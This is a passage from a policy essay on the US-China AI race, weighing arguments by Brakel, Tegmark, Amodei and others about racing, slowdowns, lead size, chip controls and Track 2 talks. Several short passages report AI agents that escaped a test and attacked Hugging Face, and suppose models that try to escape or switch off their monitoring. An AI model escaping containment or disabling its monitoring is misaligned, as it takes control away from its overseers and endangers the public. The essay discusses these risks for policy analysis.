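Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024) that an arms race makes sense only if somebody can win it. Aschenbrenner himself calls control of AI systems much smarter than humans "an unsolved technical problem". If there is some chance that the race kills everyone, Americans included, Brakel thinks Washington might do better to seek global limits. But Aschenbrenner also considers permanent Chinese dominance a catastrophe, so the answer depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is.

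Brakel then supposes that control is solvable and uses Aschenbrenner's military argument against him. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, China and Russia will probably attack before the United States gets it, which could mean nuclear war. Aschenbrenner concedes much of this. He expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", and he would offer China a deal partly to head off a last-ditch attack. But he would offer it when an American victory becomes obvious, which is also China's last chance to prevent that victory.

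*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States probably couldn't keep its progress secret until it was too late for China to act, because a project this large would show up in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. China might hold off on acting if it thought it could still win, but only in a race so close that both countries were putting nearly everything into speed.

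The main evidence that a losing country would attack comes from a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which strong safety programs came to nothing because a country that was behind started a war to stop its rival from locking in dominance. The people who run the game say it has made them much more worried about a military conflict over AI. But players risk nothing when they start a war, so the games are better evidence that people would think of attacking than that a government would do it.

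Brakel's argument also holds only if China's leaders believe superintelligence is close, and most of the evidence suggests they expect it later. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, infers the same from China's behavior, arguing that a government that believed in superintelligence would not be so calm about trailing by a year or two. The threat of a pre-emptive attack is therefore probably low for now, but it could rise quickly if Beijing came to expect superintelligence soon.

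Finally, Brakel accepts that cooperation is foolish if China will race ahead whatever the United States does. He thought in 2024 that China's more cautious voices were winning "for now", and cited a letter in which Xi praised the work of Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner who fears that AI could eliminate humanity. But he also named two influential opponents of restraint, the science minister Yin Hejun and Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed program to build human-level AI. This part of his reply has held up the worst. Although Chinese leaders now talk about loss of control far more than they did then, they still don't offer to slow down.

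### Tegmark and Krueger on a race nobody can win

Max Tegmark's argument is bolder than Brakel's. His 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* replies to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had proposed what Tegmark calls an "entente". Under this plan, a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, deny its rivals chips, and share the benefits with countries that supported it.

Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. He thinks the AI race is a suicide race because researchers are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, than to working out how to control it. Most work on making models behave trains them not to produce harmful output but doesn't stop them from having harmful goals, just as teaching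 a committed Nazi to hide his views wouldn't change them.

Tegmark's alternative is to build "tool AI", which people can control, as fast as possible and hold back AGI until its developers can prove it is safe. He wants the proof to be numerical, like the standard regulators already set for jet engines, which must have less than a 0.0001 percent chance of failing per hour. Since he also says that nobody has a workable plan for controlling AGI, his standard would amount to a ban until somebody made a scientific breakthrough.

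David Krueger expressed the same fear at the Capitol in April 2026. Responsible Statecraft quotes him as comparing the creation of superintelligence to "summoning an alien species" much smarter than humans. He thought that companies could do it within five years and that people would then struggle to remain relevant. Tegmark also spoke there about chatbots that harm young people, and said it made no sense to "legalize this kind of evil for profit because China", according to Axios. He is right, and his point doesn't depend on superintelligence. Protecting children from a chatbot doesn't reduce America's military advantage, and China already bans virtual partner services for minors.

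The case against racing to superintelligence depends heavily on how hard control is. Let *g* be the amount by which racing lowers the chance that China gets there first, and *r* the amount by which it raises the chance that everyone loses control. Racing is then worthwhile only if

*g* × (harm of Chinese dominance) > *r* × (harm of losing control).

Suppose racing lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by 30 percentage points. If it also adds one point to the risk of losing control of AI, racing makes sense for anyone who thinks Chinese dominance would be more than a thirtieth as bad as losing control. If it adds 20 points, Chinese dominance would have to be more than two-thirds as bad. Nobody knows the true figures, so people with the same values can disagree completely about the race because they disagree about an unsolved technical problem.

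A formal model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also depends on the assumed risk of catastrophe. In the model, countries can have selfish reasons to stop racing, because loss of control harms both sides and can outweigh the benefit of winning. According to the paper, without the assumption about harm, uncontrolled superintelligence would count as no worse than submission to a rival. The New Indian Express reports that the model comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race, and that its 15 percent chance of catastrophe is the median answer in a survey. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 percent has little reason to accept the model's conclusion.

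Many critics reject the premise. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute found Sanders's worries overstated, and the investor David Sacks says that legal liability already gives companies a reason to prevent misbehavior. Others accept that control is hard but fear tyranny more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even officials who take the danger seriously might go ahead, accepting a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

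### Amodei's third position

By September 2026, Amodei had moved some way towards his critics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI has started to speed up AI development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He fears that within six to twelve months such a group of agents could take over much of the internet.

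Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and governments to coordinate with China as far as possible. He added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable.

Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, a limit that Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticizes in *The Race to What?*. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", because China might lose control of its AI, or might keep control and use it to dominate democracies militarily. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei also wants tighter chip controls, action against smuggling and better protection against theft, which he thinks could widen the lead over three to five years. In his view, any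 agreement with China would have to be verifiable, or so limited that cheating would not give either side an overwhelming military advantage.

Leavy sees the plan as a gift to China, while the Chinese state newspaper Global Times sees it as a Cold War manual. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the newspaper's claim that Amodei wants to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper is partly right, since Amodei openly wants to restrict Chinese AI.

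The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two goals are compatible, because the lead grows if chip controls slow China more than the United States slows itself. But the diplomacy is awkward, because he is asking Beijing to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to hold it back.

Some people who share Dario Amodei's fears think he hasn't gone far enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that a catastrophic loss of control over AI would not spare members of Amodei's coalition.

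Bauschard accuses Amodei of a deeper inconsistency. He says Amodei warns that AI may escape human control when writing about safety, but treats it as an obedient weapon when writing about China. The charge is somewhat unfair, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities. He does better to ask why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. Amodei answers that he believes "it is possible to build AI safely" and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he too rejects the premise that Tegmark's case depends on.

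### How large the lead is

If the United States can slow down only by as much as it leads, the size of the lead matters. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and says they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. Besides using distillation, they copy methods that American companies have already proved, and benefit from stolen secrets and published research. Other estimates measure different things.

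| Source and date | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | 6–7 months | How far Chinese developers trail now |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | 13–14 months | How far they would trail without American work to follow |
| Astral Codex Ten, November 2025 | 1–2 years | What a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth in time |
| Kumari, September 2026, citing Fortune | 74 percent | The American share of the world's computing power |
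| Kumari, September 2026, citing Fortune | 75 percent of tasks at a fifth of the cost | How some Chinese models compare with American ones on tracked engineering work |

The estimates in months are reasonably consistent. America's hardware advantage is worth a year or more, but China recovers about half of that by following the United States. But none of the figures measures military power. China could have worse models and still put them into more drones and factories, which is where Astral Codex Ten expects it to do best. A six-month lead in models matches Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War only if AI soon starts to improve itself very quickly.

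### Whether America can spend part of its lead on safety

Amodei has long wanted to use some of the United States' lead over China to work on safety. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that time to make its own systems safer. The lead is now about six months, so taking that long would use up all of it.

His other time estimates don't fit together well either. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the risk, but he expects dangerous swarms of agents could arrive within a year, while his chip controls would take three to five years to have their full effect. He can't get that extra year or two from the present lead unless China also slows down.

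ChinaTalk is more optimistic, because Chinese companies have less to learn from when American companies slow down. Suppose access to American models gives Chinese companies six months of progress. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

Delaying releases, however, does little to prevent loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test. A company that keeps a dangerous model in its own data center for another six months has protected the public from misuse, but the model can still escape, and the company may use it to build the next one.

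Limits on computing power would address this danger more directly, but they would shrink the lead more. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold difference in computing power equals one to two years of progress. Because progress depends on multiplying computing power, halving it would lose about 30 percent of that time (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), or roughly four to seven months. That is most or all of the current lead. ChinaTalk expects material restrictions to take away a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, partly because Chinese companies would have less American progress to copy.

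So the claim that any slowdown lets China win is too strong. But ChinaTalk's conclusion also complicates the case some defenders make for engagement, because if the United States can slow down a little and stay ahead, it can regulate its own companies without an agreement with Beijing. It would need an agreement only for a longer slowdown, or for the halt that Tegmark and Krueger want, since China would eventually build the same dangerous systems on its own.

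### Whether China would match American restraint

China has given no sign that it would follow Amodei's plan, and its state newspapers scorned it. According to Exame, Amodei told CBS that the plan's hardest dilemma was what to do if China and other adversaries did not follow.

Tegmark thinks this is the wrong way to look at it. In a comment on the online forum LessWrong, he argues that each country would give up AGI on its own, not as a favor to the other, because neither the US government nor the Chinese Communist Party wants a company to build a machine that could remove it from power. The two governments could then work together to stop everyone else from building one.

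This is a sensible account of what the party would want if it agreed with Tegmark about control, since few organizations care more about staying in power. In the Intelligence Rising games, players who represent China tend to prioritize AI that stays under control, although this shows only how the players imagine Beijing. But self-interest doesn't restrain Beijing now if its leaders think the danger is distant, and it hasn't restrained Washington either.

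The New Indian Express singles out the case in which the leader would pause but the country behind would race to overtake it. In the Leuven model, the country behind gives up the race when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, not when it runs short of chips. Yet Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

If the model is right, people who want restraint should care a lot about the modest exchanges that limited engagement offers, since reports of real accidents could make Beijing take the danger more seriously. But China has good reason to distrust frightening news from a rival that says it wants to stay ahead. Chinese leaders would be more likely to believe their own scientists, if those scientists found a Chinese AI model trying to escape.

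## Whom the talks reach and what Beijing gains from them

A Chinese scientist who catches a model trying to escape can change Beijing's mind only if someone in power listens. The two scientists on Sanders's panel probably have that access. Xue Lan chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which the science ministry backs, and Zeng Yi has worked on it with him. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash* (2026), which gets Zeng's name wrong, reports that he told *TIME* he was "highly involved in policymaking" through national committees. Xue also helped set up a national AI safety body meant to "bridge" the gap between technical experts and policymakers.

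Fox News presented the two men's official posts as grounds for suspicion. Defenders of engagement think those posts are the best reason to talk to the men, since a professor with no official role could pass nothing on to the government. The newsletter AI Safety in China says that the views of Chinese policy experts help shape the domestic debate, though they are not government policy.

### Good messengers and poor witnesses

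An official post helps such people pass an American scientist's warning about a new danger to Beijing, because that takes access and their independence hardly matters. It doesn't help Americans find out what Beijing really thinks, which requires someone who can speak freely.

Suppose an American visitor thinks it equally likely that Chinese regulators do and don't take loss of control seriously, and a well-connected expert assures him that they do. This is the safe answer, so the expert might give it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. The American should then raise his estimate from 50 percent to only about 53. But suppose the expert admits that the regulators hardly look at the subject. If he would say this 5 percent of the time when they were serious and 20 percent of the time when they weren't, the estimate should fall from 50 percent to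 20. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a visiting delegation should give much more weight to awkward admissions than to reassurance.

By this standard, the evidence from the panel was mixed. Zeng told Sanders that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement calling for a halt to superintelligence. The Chinese government has made no such call, so Zeng and Xue weren't simply reciting its policy. A critic could answer that the position does Beijing little harm, because a ban would first stop the American companies that are ahead. On other subjects, Xue stayed closer to the official line. In the transcript Pekingnology printed, he called the idea of a US-China race inaccurate and said that China regulated AI in a "balanced way", though he admitted to "weaknesses and problems here and there".

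Zeng said that scientists must keep "a very independent role" and base what they say on science rather than benefit. Nobody outside China can check how far he is able to do this.

Xue can bring an American warning to Beijing, but he can just as easily bring Beijing's preferred view to Washington. Chinese officials have similar grounds to suspect the Americans. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) say they "made the American case" on loss of control during a trip to China, which they made as researchers and policy practitioners rather than government representatives. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that participants on both sides of one unofficial series had close government ties. But a Chinese expert who contradicts Xi takes a much bigger risk than an American expert, who can publicly attack the president's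 AI policy and still be invited to the next meeting.

### Whether informal talks have changed Chinese policy

There is no good public evidence that an informal dialogue on AI has changed a Chinese policy.

The nearest case is the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings (2025), its unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts had found agreement on this point before the two presidents endorsed it. But the order of events doesn't prove that the experts caused the agreement, and China's position may not have moved far. A year earlier, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that the Chinese seemed receptive to keeping AI out of nuclear command. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes "months of reported resistance" before the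 agreement, so somebody may have persuaded Beijing, but it could as easily have been American diplomats as academics. The result was also modest, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the declaration was not a formal agreement.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is a weaker case. Foreign contacts helped to inspire it, but it has no power over companies.

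People who run these dialogues tend to make modest claims for them. R. David Edelman, a former US official, has spent seven years in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua. When his colleague Ryan Hass asked him on a Brookings podcast what he would say to cynics about such talks, Edelman said that officials don't have time for hundred-hour discussions and fifty-page studies, so outsiders can look for ideas on which the two countries might agree. The governments can then take up the ideas or deny any connection with them. He hoped the outsiders had contributed better ideas than officials would otherwise have had, but he didn't name a policy that had changed as a result.

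The claim is hard to test because the talks are deniable. A Chinese ministry that adopted an idea from a Track 2 meeting would have good reason not to say where it came from, so the lack of proof is consistent both with the meetings influencing policy and with their achieving nothing.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither Beijing nor Washington has a single body with the ability to test models, authority over national security, and access to the top leaders. A warning about a dangerous model might therefore reach an official who lacks either the expertise to understand it or the power to act on it.

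### What Beijing gains in standing

A week after the Capitol panel, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reported that scholars from the two countries had issued a "joint warning". Xue is the institute's dean. Universities everywhere publicize such events, but the report illustrates the critics' complaint that a Chinese institution with ties to the state can use an American event to look like a responsible partner.

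The complaint is stronger when it is about who writes the rules. A *Washington Post* editorial against Sanders's approach pointed out that his Chinese guests had argued for involving the United Nations. Beijing has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and backs two UN initiatives on AI. By contrast, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Edelman explains that companies and civil society are generally not invited to "intergovernmental" UN processes. That would shut out the mostly American companies that build the best models.

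Still, a video link to a Senate panel probably gave China little prestige compared with what Trump has given it. In September he received Xi at the White House on Xi's first state visit to Washington in more than a decade. The objection that talks flatter Beijing therefore applies more strongly to the official ones.

Because China wants standing, the other side can also ask for something in return. Organizers could, for example, invite Chinese developers to present at a conference only if they had published safety tests for their latest models. This would require very little of an American host, and companies would have to earn the respectability that critics don't want to give away.

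### Chips for safety

In the most tempting bargain, "chips for safety", the United States would ease its export controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer says Washington should reject any such deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. In her Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Catherine Thorbecke also argues against trading chip access or a tariff truce for promises about risks that cross borders.

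There are good reasons for this position. A chip is useful from the day it arrives, and the United States can't get it back if China breaks its promise a year later. A promise to test models carefully is also much harder to check than a shipment of chips. And if Beijing can get chips in exchange for safety rules, it has a reason to hold back rules it would otherwise adopt for its own protection.

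Many people on the Chinese side most want to discuss export controls, so Washington has less to offer if it refuses to discuss chips. After the Geneva talks of 2024, Geopolitechs reported that most Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI, including the limits imposed by American controls and sanctions.

Limited engagement can survive this, because a government doesn't need concessions in return for accepting a warning that its hospitals are under attack. An article that Project Syndicate published after Geneva proposed several targeted bargains instead of a single grand one, and some of these might not involve chips. Engagement for restraint, including the treaty Sanders wants, would require negotiating about chips. Any treaty that limited the training of the largest models would have to limit or count the computing power used to train them, and China would be unlikely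 to accept a permanent cap while the United States kept both more chips and the right to refuse sales.

### Whether controls and talks are compatible

Some defenders think the United States should restrict chips and talk about safety at the same time. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* makes this case in reply to Zilan Qian, who had argued that Americans damage safety work with China when they call export controls "AI safety". The writer, who works on export controls, agrees that no one should expect Chinese researchers to welcome the controls, since they create winners and losers. But the writer argues that having fewer advanced chips in circulation reduces the risk of catastrophe, regardless of who objects.

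The author admits that controls hamper engagement but thinks a division of labor helps. The US government and RAND can work on controls while groups such as METR and Concordia talk to Chinese developers, who needn't hold the controls against those groups.

This division works best for small nonprofits. RAND, the author's own example, works on controls and has also published advice on how to engage with China. The official talks have no such division. Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, heads a department that helped draft the latest chip curbs, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Rediff reports that Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI in a CNBC interview, and said in the same interview that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

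A Chinese official could easily suspect that safety talks are another way to contain China. A social media account tied to the state broadcaster has made that claim, and the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow AI development as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The suspicion may be wrong about most of the scientists, but it is at least partly right about people who say openly that they want both safety and a bigger American lead.

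Washington has tried to keep AI talks separate from export controls. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that export controls weren't on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. But that discussion was part of the trade talks, and unofficial meetings also mix the subjects. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) records a Track 2 dialogue in Beijing that covered both semiconductors and AI.

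The separation was tested in November. On the 16th, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Trump administration announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters would need licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipients had American headquarters. (The *Silicon Ranch* post had suggested almost the opposite, selling China no chips but letting its companies rent computing power with some monitoring.) China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. The rules took effect on the 19th, while Trump and Xi were meeting, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI and didn't mention chips.

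This is encouraging for people who think controls and talks can coexist, although a line in a summit statement is weak evidence. But the summit could affect American chip policy without anyone putting chips on the agenda. Trump had reportedly put off tougher chip limits before the trip. Asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is Xi's best option. A friendly dialogue on AI risk would give Washington another reason to avoid upsetting Beijing.

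The two governments can formally separate AI safety from export controls, but each will still think about one when it negotiates the other. Calling for separation also favors Washington, because it leaves the existing controls in place. The topics most likely to stay on the agenda are those worth discussing whatever happens with chips, such as warnings about an escaped agent. Any proposal that requires China to reveal how much computing power it has will immediately raise the dispute over export controls.

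### Who is allowed to talk

In an April post, Bessent attacked Sanders for letting foreigners on a panel advise Americans on AI rules. He compared the panel to consulting Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president, about the economy, according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*. Fifteen days after the panel he was in Beijing, announcing that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking". He said such talks were possible "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

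By November, Bessent's agenda overlapped with that of the people he had mocked. *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (HeadTopics, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Xue had suggested at the Capitol that scientists from the two countries develop safety standards and protocols together. Sanders wanted top scientists to share technical information, but he also wanted a treaty to ban superintelligence, which Bessent has shown no interest in.

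Bessent could argue that a government negotiating in secret, with its intelligence agencies behind it, is in a different position from a senator who invites foreign guests to help make the case for changing domestic law. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the panel very well. In the remarks that Pekingnology printed, neither Chinese guest proposed an American law, and Xue described what China was doing to regulate AI in answer to a question from Sanders.

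For the administration, the dispute is mostly over who may talk and for what purpose, but some critics go further. Michael Sobolik objects to partnering with the Chinese Communist Party in discussions about AI. His objection would seem to apply more to a meeting with a vice premier than to one with two professors, unless he doesn't consider talks between governments a partnership. Krueger, at the other extreme, thinks that almost any conversation is better than none. In *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders*, he supports this with a moving story that doesn't help anyone decide what to say. He recalls a colleague from a country that had been through a civil war, where people whose families had been tortured and murdered still recognized that they had to talk to the other side.

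Officials can't do all of the talking because they lack the expertise. Kimmel points out that much of it is in laboratories, universities and think tanks in both countries, and he wants Washington to publicly ask experts there which safety efforts would fail without the other government. Washington also can't choose only the Chinese experts it likes because, as Sheehan notes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, both the participants and the agenda will be subject to negotiation.

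Scientists will probably keep holding their own meetings, and some formats suit them better than a televised panel. IAPS's *International AI Safety Dialogues*, a guide for organizers, focuses on events without official representatives, where most participants have a technical background. Such a meeting can't commit a government to anything, so participants should say plainly whom they advise and who pays them.

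Scientists also don't have to rely on each other's honesty as much as diplomats do. If a Beijing laboratory reports that a Chinese model with published weights switches off its monitoring, an American laboratory can download the model and run the same test, so it hardly matters which committee the Chinese scientist sits on. This check doesn't work for models that a company keeps private, or for a scientist's claims about what his government intends to do.
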